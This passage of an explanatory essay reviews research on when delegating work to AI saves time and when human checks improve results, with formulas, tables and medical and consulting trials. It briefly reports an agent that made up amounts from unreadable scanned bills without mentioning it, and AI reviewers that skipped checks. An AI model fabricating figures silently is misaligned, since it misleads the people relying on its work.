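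*Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, found that performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions, because the extra answers were irrelevant or unusable. Answering the extra questions also took up the user's time.

### Agreeing on the specification before work starts

A person and an AI can also settle the specification before the work begins. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 software projects based on real jobs from the freelancing site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and questioned a simulated client until it chose to stop, then had to build the software without further contact. In a separate run, it answered questions about what the client wanted, which showed whether it had understood the replies.

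GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 87.5% on understanding the requirements, but only 67% of its projects passed every test, so a good specification evidently doesn't guarantee good software. Among the nine models, those that scored higher on understanding the requirements also built better software, though more capable models would probably do better at both.

Unlike most real clients, the simulated client knew the complete requirements from the start. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange. The rest came up later, and an agent that asks questions only before it starts building would miss any that the client hadn't yet thought of.

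### Standing instructions and growing test sets

Somebody who does the same task every month can keep an instruction file that the AI reads at the start of each session. The manager could record her rule about refunds there and never have to explain it again. But the file can only contain rules she has already discovered, and it can go out of date. The AI may also fail to follow it, because having the requirements in view doesn't guarantee that a model will apply them. When Laban and colleagues had the simulated user repeat all earlier requirements in every message, GPT-4o's score rose only from 59% to 65%.

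Companies that build chatbots rely on standing instructions too. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five people who develop such products. The developers typically released a version, found cases it handled badly, added a rule and looked at a few new outputs to see whether it felt right. One spent two months adjusting prompts and eventually had to settle for the result. A new rule can also break something that used to work, and a quick look at a few outputs may not reveal the problem.

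Lee and Kahng's remedy is to build a set of test cases along with the prompt. Their tool generates difficult examples, and the person marks where the AI went wrong and explains why. The tool then proposes a new rule and runs the revised prompt on every case so far. The manager could similarly keep unusual orders from past months, with their correct totals, and test each new version of her instructions on them.

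Researchers tested the tool with 16 students, who wrote instructions for an AI to moderate online comments, once with the tool and once with an ordinary prompt editor. The students had up to ten minutes each time and then judged 20 real comments themselves. The researchers compared these judgments with the AI's, using a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the AI removes acceptable comments or lets bad ones through. The average score was 0.69 with the tool and 0.56 without it. Nine of the 16 students put concrete examples in their instructions when they used the tool, compared with two when they didn't.

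The study was small, and the ordinary editor lacked both the AI's suggestions and its test cases, so it is unclear how much the growing test set contributed. Still, several students said that borderline comments made them work out where their own limits were. The tool seems to have helped them form their criteria as well as write them down.

### Who is specifying when the AI asks?

An AI that asks good questions takes over part of specification. If it asks the manager whether a November refund counts against October, it has found a gap that she missed, and finding such gaps is one of the hardest parts of specification. The engineer who worried about Postgres wished that an AI would stop and ask him what he really wanted.

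When Claude Code lists several approaches, the user still chooses, but the AI has shaped the choice. The same was true in Lee and Kahng's experiment, where the AI chose the difficult cases, suggested reasons for the students' verdicts and drafted the new rules. The students could reject any of this, and they felt at least as much in control as with the ordinary editor. But they judged the 20 comments after working with the tool, so the match may have been closer partly because they had adopted some of the AI's criteria.

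The image experiments suggest that an AI can safely fill a gap without asking when people have no exact result in mind. In that case the secret rewriting did no measurable harm, but when people did want an exact result, it removed more than half the benefit of the better model. The AI often can't tell from the prompt which situation it is in. The manager's request doesn't mention refunds, which could mean that she has no opinion about them or that she forgot to say they must come out.

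## When does handing a task to AI save time?

Delegating a task to AI saves time only if writing the request, answering the AI's questions and checking the result take less time than the work itself. Suppose the sales manager needs two hours to write the October report alone. She needs five minutes to write a prompt and 15 to check a draft, and 60% of drafts are good enough to send. She can use these figures to work out whether to delegate the report.

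### One try or several

Let H be the time she needs alone, P the time to prompt, R the time to check, and w the chance that a draft passes. Suppose she gives the AI one try and writes the report herself if the draft fails. She always spends P + R, and with probability 1 − w she spends H as well, so her expected time is

P + R + (1 − w)H

With her numbers, the expected total is 5 + 15 + 0.4 × 120 = 68 minutes. Delegation saves time when the total is less than H, so w must exceed (P + R)/H. Her threshold is 20/120, or about 17%. Even an AI that failed four times out of five would save her a few minutes on average, because a failed try adds only 20 minutes.

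She could also keep asking until a draft passes. If every try has the same chance of success, w, she needs 1/w tries on average, and her expected time is (P + R)/w, or 33 minutes. This method saves time when w is above the same threshold as for the first method.

Using the AI can take longer than doing the task by hand if checking is slow. If the accounts department had no total to compare with, she might have to trace every figure back to the orders, which could take 100 minutes. One try would then take 153 minutes on average and retrying would take 175, even though the AI succeeds as often as before. To save time, it would have to succeed on more than 87.5% of tries.

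The retry formula is probably too optimistic. A second try has the same chance of success as the first if the AI failed through bad luck, but if the manager forgot to mention refunds, every draft may fail until she notices. Laban and colleagues found that models keep building on an early misreading, which also suggests the formula is too optimistic. But a failed draft may show her what to add to the prompt, and she will probably check the second draft faster.

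Both formulas also leave out the minutes the AI spends working, which is reasonable only if she can do something else in the meantime. The first formula adds two full hours of her time for every failed draft, though she could often repair one in ten minutes.

### OpenAI's version of the calculation

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) does nearly the same calculation with data from OpenAI's test of AI on professional work. It covers 220 tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck, from 44 occupations. Professional graders compared the AI's work with an expert's without being told which was which. The expert needed 404 minutes on average, and a grader needed 109 minutes to assess the results. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, and graders preferred its work 39% of the time.

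The table shows how many times faster the work is with each model. A figure below 1 means using the AI takes longer than doing the work by hand.

| Model | Graders preferred the AI's work | Counting only the model's time | One try, then the expert does it | Retries until success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
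| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The threshold (P + R)/H is about 27% or 28% for all four models. GPT-4o falls below it and so wastes time, while o4-mini barely breaks even. GPT-4o is the fastest model in the table, but its speed hardly matters when checking the output takes 109 minutes.

These estimates are strict in one respect, because a draft passes only if graders prefer it to the expert's work. Other experts who reviewed the losing GPT-5 drafts most often called them acceptable but weaker, and only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert had to redo only that share of the losing drafts, about 82% of all drafts would pass and trying the AI once would make the work 2.2 times faster. The estimates are generous in other respects, because they include no time for writing the request and, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, leave out the cost of catastrophic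 mistakes.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) replaces the assumption that a failed draft needs a complete redo with a range from no repair to a full redo. This puts GPT-5's speedup between 1.12 and 3.56 times. Even a perfect model that answered instantly could make this work only 3.7 times faster, because the work takes 404 minutes without AI and checking takes 109. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, but they can't exceed that limit unless checking becomes faster. Checking may already be faster in practice, because the graders compared at least two pieces of work, while someone checking a draft she requested has only one to read.

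### Errors that the check misses

The formulas so far assume that the manager catches every bad draft. Let q be the chance that a draft really is correct, d the share of bad drafts she catches, and L the time that a missed error costs later. With one try, the expected cost is

P + R + (1 − q)dH + (1 − q)(1 − d)L

Suppose q is 0.6, she catches 70% of bad drafts, and each one she misses takes ten hours of corrections and apologies. Delegating then takes an average of 20 + 33.6 + 72, or about 126 minutes. Writing the report by hand takes 120 minutes, so delegating no longer saves time.

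She may not notice this, because she spends only 54 minutes on the report. The other 72 minutes come later and may fall to somebody else. She also overrates the AI, because 72% of drafts pass her check but only 60% are correct.

Lijo, an independent researcher, therefore recommends reporting time savings together with the amount of time lost per error that would cancel them out. The manager saves about 66 minutes per report and lets through 12 errors in every 100 reports, so delegating saves time overall only if each error takes less than about 553 minutes to put right. Lijo makes the same calculation for an experiment in which consultants did a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes instead of 37.7, but only 60% got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without AI. Using GPT-4 saved time overall only if a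 wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to put right.

The consultants' results show that people also make mistakes without AI, but the formula ignores those mistakes. If 5% of the manager's own reports contained an error she missed, writing one by hand would take 150 minutes once the time lost to those errors is counted. Delegating would take about 134 minutes, including the time lost to her own mistakes when she has to redo a draft, so it would again save time.

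The formula also treats checking time as fixed, but the manager can decide how long to check. Lijo models checking as a search in which the checker finds the same share of the remaining errors in each extra minute. If the manager catches 70% of the bad drafts in 15 minutes, Lijo's model gives these results for the report.

| Checking time | Bad drafts caught | Average time by the clock | Average cost with missed errors |
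|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 33% | 26 minutes | 187 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 70% | 54 minutes | 126 minutes |
| 34 minutes | 93% | 84 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 99% | 113 minutes | 115 minutes |

The manager should therefore keep delegating the report to AI and check the output for about 34 minutes. That much checking makes delegation worthwhile again, even though it looks slower by the clock. Checking for too long also does much less harm than stopping too early.

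A better AI would mostly save her time. If 80% of drafts were correct instead of 60%, her best checking time would fall to about 25 minutes, but about 2.6% of her reports would still go out with an error, because she would stop checking sooner, once another minute of checking would save her less than a minute. The error rate would fall below 2.6% only if the AI made errors in fewer than 2.6% of drafts, and then she shouldn't check at all. To be 95% confident that the AI was that reliable, she would need to check about 115 reports in a row without finding an error, which at one a month would take more than nine years.

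The model assumes that all errors are equally easy to find, which isn't true in practice. But its prediction that too much trust makes work faster and worse doesn't depend on exactly how reviewers search for errors. Lijo tested this prediction on AI reviewers of short financial briefs written by another AI. When he told them that 3% of the briefs contained an error, although 30% did, they did no checking in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When he told them the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. He did not test people, who may respond differently.

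### Chains of steps

The manager could also divide the report into steps and decide who does each one. In Demirer and colleagues' model of this choice, a person checks a chain of AI steps only at the end, and if any step has failed, the AI repeats the whole chain. The expected human time is therefore the time needed to prompt and check the last step, divided by the product of all the steps' success rates.

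Suppose the report has three steps: fetching the orders, sorting out the refunds and writing the text. The AI succeeds at them 95%, 80% and 95% of the time, and each attempt at a single step takes the manager ten minutes to prompt and check. She can sort out the refunds by hand in eight minutes, but each of the other two steps would take her much longer than ten. Using the AI for the refunds alone would take her 10/0.8 = 12.5 minutes on average, so she is faster by hand at that step.

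She spends less time if the AI does all three steps in one chain, even though she does the refunds better than it does. The chain succeeds 72% of the time and takes her 10/0.722 = 13.9 minutes. If she kept the refunds, she would have to stop the AI, check what it had done so far and then start it again. The AI's first and last steps would then take her 10/0.95 = 10.5 minutes each, and the eight minutes for refunds would bring the total to 29.1 minutes. The chain stays faster until the AI's success rate on refunds falls to about 38%.

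An example from Demirer and colleagues is more extreme. The AI succeeds at the middle step only 30% of the time, so the chain fails in about three tries out of four. The chain still takes 15.6 units of time, compared with 35.4 if each step goes to the person or the AI, whichever does it better alone. A failed try takes only four units, while the first step alone would take a person 25.

The order of the steps matters too. In another of their examples, a workflow has two steps that suit AI and two that don't. If they alternate, the fastest arrangement uses no AI. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, one check can cover both, and the fastest arrangement has the AI do both. The number of tasks in a job that an AI could do is therefore a poor guide to how much time it will save.

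All of this assumes that the final check finds any error in the chain and takes no longer than checking the last step alone. The manager can easily find a mistake with refunds by comparing her total with the accounts, but many errors in the middle of a chain don't show up in a comparison like this. If she catches only 70% of failures and each missed one adds 600 minutes, as before, the chain takes about 75 minutes on average. Checking the first and last steps separately and sorting out the refunds by hand takes about 47, provided she makes no mistakes of her own. At that catch rate, the chain is faster only if a missed error adds less than about 225 minutes.

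The model also assumes that steps fail independently, which is unlikely if one misunderstanding affects them all. The AI may get every step right or every step wrong, depending on whether it understood the request. The chance that the whole chain succeeds would then be higher than the product of the steps' success rates, but trying again after a failure would help less.

### Why a small improvement can change a lot

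As AI becomes more reliable, every existing arrangement takes a little less time, until a different arrangement becomes the fastest. Demirer and colleagues show this with an easy step that takes a person eight minutes by hand and a hard step that takes six. They measure the AI's quality by its success rate on the easy step, and its success rate on the hard step is always much lower.

Below a quality of 0.5, the person does everything by hand, which takes 14 minutes. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, the AI does the easy step, a person checks it, and the total time falls slowly to a little over ten minutes. Above 0.92, chaining both steps is fastest, and the total falls to four minutes as quality approaches 1. More than six of the ten minutes saved come from raising quality from about 0.92 to 1.

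At 0.92, the person also goes from doing the hard step herself to not seeing it at all, even though the AI still gets it right only about 40% of the time. A firm could therefore buy several generations of better AI, see little benefit, and then reorganise a department after a modest upgrade. It might also have to change which tasks belong to which job, but the model doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

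### Do real workflows contain chains?

Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in two datasets. One was O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. It doesn't list the tasks in sequence, so they had a language model order them. The other was a catalogue of business processes whose steps practitioners had already ordered. They used Anthropic's records of what people use Claude for to identify which steps AI was performing.

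The first test was whether AI steps come in unbroken runs. The average run was 1.45 steps long in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages are small, but larger than those in 1,000 random rearrangements of the data.

Among similar tasks in different occupations, AI was more likely to perform a task if it also performed the one immediately before or after. The difference was four to six percentage points in the stricter comparisons. Whether AI performed tasks two places away made no clear difference. The business processes had too few similar steps for this test.

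Finally, Demirer and colleagues tested whether people use AI less when the steps that suit it are scattered. People did use it less in the business processes, but in the occupations the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. They suggest that the effect shows up only where the order of the steps is recorded properly. That's plausible, but the business process data are also imperfect, because each step takes its AI label from the most similar O*NET task, and only 4% of the steps were labelled as done by AI.

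These are associations, as the paper acknowledges, and neighbouring tasks may resemble each other in ways the comparisons didn't capture. More fundamentally, the data don't show where people checked the work. If someone asks Claude for help with two consecutive tasks and carefully reads both answers, the tasks count as a run of two, but they aren't a two-step chain in the model. The tests therefore support the idea that AI use clusters, but they don't show that people skip the checks in between.

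### What trials with developers found

All these formulas need a value for H, the time the work would have taken without AI, and people are bad at estimating it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured it in two trials with experienced open-source developers (METR, 2026). The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

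In the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers thought it had made them 20% faster. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's code suggestions and spent 9% of their time cleaning up its code. These figures suggest a low w and a high R, but the 44% can't be used directly in the formula because a suggestion is usually much smaller than a whole task.

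The trial was small, with 16 developers and 246 tasks. Lijo reanalysed the data and found that the typical task took 19% longer with AI, while total hours rose by 24%. With a method designed for small samples, the range for the 19% figure just included zero. Each task was done only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody can tell which tasks AI helped with, and the share of tasks it helped with could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

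The tools have changed so much since then that the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2025) already suspected that the slowdown might not generalize, and thought the more robust lesson was that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

The second trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial were now an estimated 18% faster with AI, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new developers were an estimated 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both ranges include zero, so AI may not have saved either group time.

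METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks with the largest savings. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

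### One step or the whole task

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of different ways to delegate in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*. They recorded 48 freelancers doing 16 tasks, including data analysis, writing and design, with any tools they liked. Compared with people who didn't use AI, those who used it for a particular step were 24.3% faster, and those who relied on it for the whole task were 17.7% slower.

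Wang and colleagues call the second approach automation, but the people who used it spent much of their time reviewing and debugging the AI's work, so their approach resembled a chain with a check at the end. This fits the idea that a long chain is a poor choice when the AI is unreliable and errors are hard to find.

The evidence for the slowdown is very thin, however. Only about a quarter of the freelancers used AI, and three-quarters of those used it for single steps, which leaves about three people who delegated the whole task. They also chose to delegate it, and Wang and colleagues think that people with less expertise were more likely to make that choice. They might therefore have been slower even without AI.

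The researchers also had AI agents do the tasks alone. The agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed successfully, but their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. One agent couldn't read some scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. This kind of error is hard to catch because the spreadsheet looks just like a correct one. The agents used models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and current models fail less often.

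In one case, an agent got stuck looking for the right files, so a person found them and the agent did the analysis. The agent produced a correct result and finished the analysis 68.7% faster than the person working alone. Dividing the steps this way works less well than a chain when every step is fairly reliable, but here the agent had already failed at the first step.

### Time saved on work nobody would have done

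Trials are becoming harder to run, so METR (2026) also tried estimating H from transcripts. It used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work in 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its staff. Depending on the person, the estimated time was 1.5 to 13 times what they had actually spent. The person with the highest ratio usually had more than two agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1 and 1.5.

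METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on productivity gains because the sessions include only work for which people chose to use AI. For example, someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done overall. METR (2026) makes a similar point about an estimate, based on Claude transcripts, that AI cuts the time for a task by 80%. Because people regularly use Claude for only about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, the estimate implies that output rises by about 17%, and METR thinks even that is probably too high.

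People also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight code changes by one METR employee, about half wouldn't have existed without AI. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work where the time saved is much greater than the value gained. For this reason, when METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, it tried to measure how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. The median answers were 1.4 to 2 times the value they would have created without AI, though METR doubts that the gain is that large.

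For such tasks, H is the wrong comparison. Suppose the sales manager spends 20 minutes prompting and checking an AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken her two days by hand. By the formula, she has saved nearly two days. But she would never have built it without AI, so she has spent 20 minutes on a dashboard that may or may not be worth that time to the directors.

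## Does a human check make the result better?

A check improves the result only if the person corrects more errors than she introduces. In the time formulas, the sales manager could catch or miss a bad draft, but she never ruined a good one. In practice, she might change a correct figure because it looks too low.

Suppose the AI is right with probability a, and the person corrects a share r of its errors and spoils a share b of its correct outputs. The final accuracy is

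a + (1 − a)r − ab

Suppose the manager corrects 30% of the AI's wrong figures (r) and spoils 5% of its right ones (b). If the AI gets 70 figures in 100 right, she corrects nine of the 30 wrong ones and spoils 3.5 of the 70 right ones, which raises accuracy from 70% to 75.5%. If the AI gets 90 right, she corrects three and spoils 4.5, which lowers accuracy from 90% to 88.5%. Her rates are the same in both cases, but in the second there are fewer wrong figures to correct and more right ones to spoil.

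The check stops helping when a, the share of figures the AI gets right, exceeds r/(r + b), where r is the share of wrong figures the checker corrects and b is the share of right figures she spoils. Here that threshold is about 86%. It depends only on the ratio of r to b, so it would rise to about 92% if she corrected twice as many errors or spoiled half as many good figures.

### What the formula leaves out

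r and b depend on the task. The manager can correct most wrong totals because the accounts department has the right ones, but she may be unable to tell whether the AI has correctly explained why a customer left. r and b can also change as the AI improves. The manager may check less, as in Lijo's model, and the few errors left may be the hardest to see. If so, r falls, and the check stops helping sooner than the formula predicts.

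Some errors also matter more than others. With an AI that is 90% accurate, she adds 4.5 errors for every three she removes. Her check is still worthwhile if each error she removes is more than 1.5 times as harmful as each one she adds, for instance if she corrects wrong totals and spoils only the wording.

The formula also assumes that she always sends out a report. If she can tell that a total is wrong but can't correct it, she doesn't improve accuracy, but she can hold the report back.

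The formula compares checked work with what the AI would have produced alone. Someone who used to write the report herself is more likely to compare it with her own work, and she could reach the opposite conclusion about whether the result is better.

### Better than the person, worse than the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) makes both comparisons. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI than language models. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

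| Person and AI together, compared with | Difference |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, when creating something | +0.19 |
| The better of the two, where the person was stronger | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference between creative tasks and decisions probably isn't.

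One of the experiments shows how much the result depends on the person. It kept the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same across several tasks. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. To raise accuracy from 73% to 90%, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they changed any of its correct answers to wrong ones.

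Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. But part of the pattern arises because a stronger AI gives more correct answers that people can change to wrong ones.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI, found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. There had been some reason to think that better AI would solve this problem, because the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out. For *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents found and read the studies, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier collection. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that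 also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments.

This comparison is a little unfair to the combination. Nobody knows for certain before an experiment whether the person or the AI will do better, so an office that has to choose will sometimes choose wrongly. Many of the studies also probably used models that are now out of date, because peer review takes time. Better models would raise a, which would make a human check less useful unless people got better at checking too.

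Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The earlier analysis provided little evidence on this, because only three of its experiments had divided the work in advance. The new result is only an association, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as a reason for further experiments. If those experiments confirm it, it may be better to have the manager handle the refunds and the AI handle the chart than to have both decide everything.

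### Talking to the AI

Many older experiments gave people a recommendation they could only accept or reject. When people prompt an AI, they can also ask why, object or try a different approach, which may make them better at catching errors.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People answered first alone and then in conversation with one of two models. Alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71% and Llama-3.1-8B got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 points, and the pairs also beat GPT-4o alone. Working with Llama raised people's accuracy by 16 points, even though Llama alone scored lower than they did.

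People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. With GPT-4o, they went from a wrong answer to a right one on an estimated 29% of questions and from right to wrong on 8.6%. These rates describe changes to the person's own answers, not the AI's, so they aren't r and b.

Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw the AI's advice and an explanation but couldn't reply. On every question where the AI was wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. They got only 21–38% of the gain they would have made by always picking the right answer when they and the AI disagreed.

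Conversation may well explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different questions, people and AI systems. A stronger test would randomly assign people to discuss an answer or just read it. People also varied in how well they worked with AI, and those who did best alone weren't always the best with it. Those who were good at working out what information the AI had gained more from using it, though they were no better at solving problems alone.

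### Doctors and diagnoses

Medical trials are a stricter test because the people are experts and the researchers often measure the AI alone too. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' scores on written cases. The median score without it was 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Many doctors had little experience with such tools, and poor prompting may have contributed to the lack of improvement.

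*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a more structured approach with 70 doctors and the same cases. A customised version of GPT-4 gave its own diagnosis, compared it with the doctor's, listed where they disagreed and invited discussion. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary reference works, 82% when they wrote their own answer before seeing the AI's, and 85% when they saw the AI's first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the doctors who used it.

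The AI checked the work of the doctors who answered first, much as Fitts and colleagues recommended in 1951. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases but fell in 8%, so a check by AI, like one by a person, can make a good answer worse.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports a trial in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and the rest saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats: a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses or a step-by-step explanation. The step-by-step explanation raised accuracy by 12.2 points over working without AI. The brief answer raised it by 5 points and the list by 2.5, but both gains were too small to rule out chance.

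This trial comes close to measuring r and b. When GPT-4 gave step-by-step explanations, it was right in 80% of cases. Radiologists rejected its correct diagnoses at most 9.2% of the time and its wrong ones about 70% of the time, but GPT-4 alone was still more accurate than they were. By the formula, they can therefore have corrected no more than about 37% of its errors. In nearly half or more of the cases where they rejected a wrong diagnosis, they must have replaced it with another wrong one.

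However, GPT-4 made only four errors across the 20 cases in that format, so the estimate could change a good deal with other cases. The trial also didn't account for a radiologist's ability to order another test when in doubt about a diagnosis.

The medical evidence is still thin. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found only ten that met their criteria. In the two whose overall diagnostic and management scores they could combine, AI added about five points, but the predicted effect in a new setting ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Doctors using AI did not always do better than AI alone.

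### The jagged frontier

Experts can also do worse with AI than without it. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The "frontier" is the boundary between what AI can and can't do, and it is jagged because AI may be able to do one task but not another that looks equally hard to a person.

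About half the consultants worked on 18 tasks that GPT-4 could handle, such as coming up with ideas for a new shoe and writing a plan to market it. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it, and graders rated their work over 40% higher.

The researchers gave the other half of the consultants a task designed to be beyond GPT-4's ability. They had to advise a company's chief executive on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet of sales figures and notes from interviews with managers. The spreadsheet seemed to contain the answer, but a careful reading of the interviews revealed details that changed it. A person could work this out with some effort, whereas GPT-4 tended to confidently recommend a brand based on the misleading figures.

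Lijo drew on this task to calculate what a wrong answer may cost. Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70% of those who had only GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had training in prompting. The training included advice on GPT-4's weaknesses, but it may also have encouraged people to rely on the model more. Graders gave higher ratings to recommendations from consultants who used AI, even when those consultants had chosen the wrong brand.

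If GPT-4 had been wrong every time, the 60–70% would be r, and the consultants would look like excellent checkers compared with the AI alone. But they did badly compared with colleagues who had no AI, because many of them accepted a wrong answer to a question they could have answered themselves.

The researchers chose the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the loss of about 19 points doesn't show how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work. The data are also old. *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026, two and a half years after the working paper came out (Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026). Today's models would probably pick the right brand, but they still fail at some tasks that seem no harder than the ones they do well, and users have to guess which.

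### Why people miss errors

People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. This is called automation bias, and training alone doesn't seem to eliminate it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

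Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases came with flawed recommendations, so the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial probably overstates the bias, however, because it had no group without AI. It compared doctors given bad advice with doctors given good advice. Doctors who completely ignored bad advice would still have scored lower, because they would have lacked the help that good advice gave the others. Some of the 14-point difference therefore comes from this missing help, and the rest comes from being misled.

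Language models' errors are also hard to notice because the models write equally well when they are wrong. If a junior colleague misunderstands the October figures, a vague sentence or a missing step may alert the manager, but an AI that has counted refunds as sales will describe the result as clearly as if it were correct. The graders who preferred the AI users' wrong recommendations may have had the same difficulty.

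An explanation helps only if the reader tests it. Spitzer and colleagues think step-by-step explanations helped the radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right. But when GPT-4 gave a correct diagnosis with a faulty explanation, radiologists in the step-by-step group accepted the diagnosis 94% of the time, slightly more often than when the explanation was sound. The list of five diagnoses seems to have been especially misleading. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists chose it in 63–80% of cases, compared with 25–31% for a wrong brief answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. People who choose from approaches listed by a coding agent may also overlook alternatives.

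A checker is also more likely to catch an error if she works out the answer before reading the AI's. The manager will notice a wrong total if she adds up the northern orders before she opens the draft. If she reads the draft first, she only judges whether its total is plausible, and a total that mistakenly includes refunds usually looks plausible.

The evidence is mixed on whether people should always answer before seeing the AI's view. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first did no better overall and scored about nine points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was better than the doctors on average, so its influence usually helped them.

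The doctors also influenced the AI. In a sample of cases where it saw the doctor's answer first, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it answered first. The researchers had told it to ignore the doctor's answer, but it evidently didn't always do so. Everett and colleagues warn that an AI's second opinion may therefore be less independent than it looks. Someone using AI to check their own answer should ask for its view before revealing theirs, ideally in a new conversation.

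### Helping people notice

Warnings can help people decide where to look. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one with 72 doctors who had training in AI. The doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light with a score. The score was the average rating three other AI models gave the recommendation.

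Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a range from 1.4 to 13.9. This is encouraging, but besides reminding doctors to be careful, the traffic light showed them which answers three other models had flagged as doubtful. The doctors may have looked harder at those cases, or they may have trusted the lights more than ChatGPT. If they trusted the lights, the other models did much of the checking, and an error that all three missed would get a green light.

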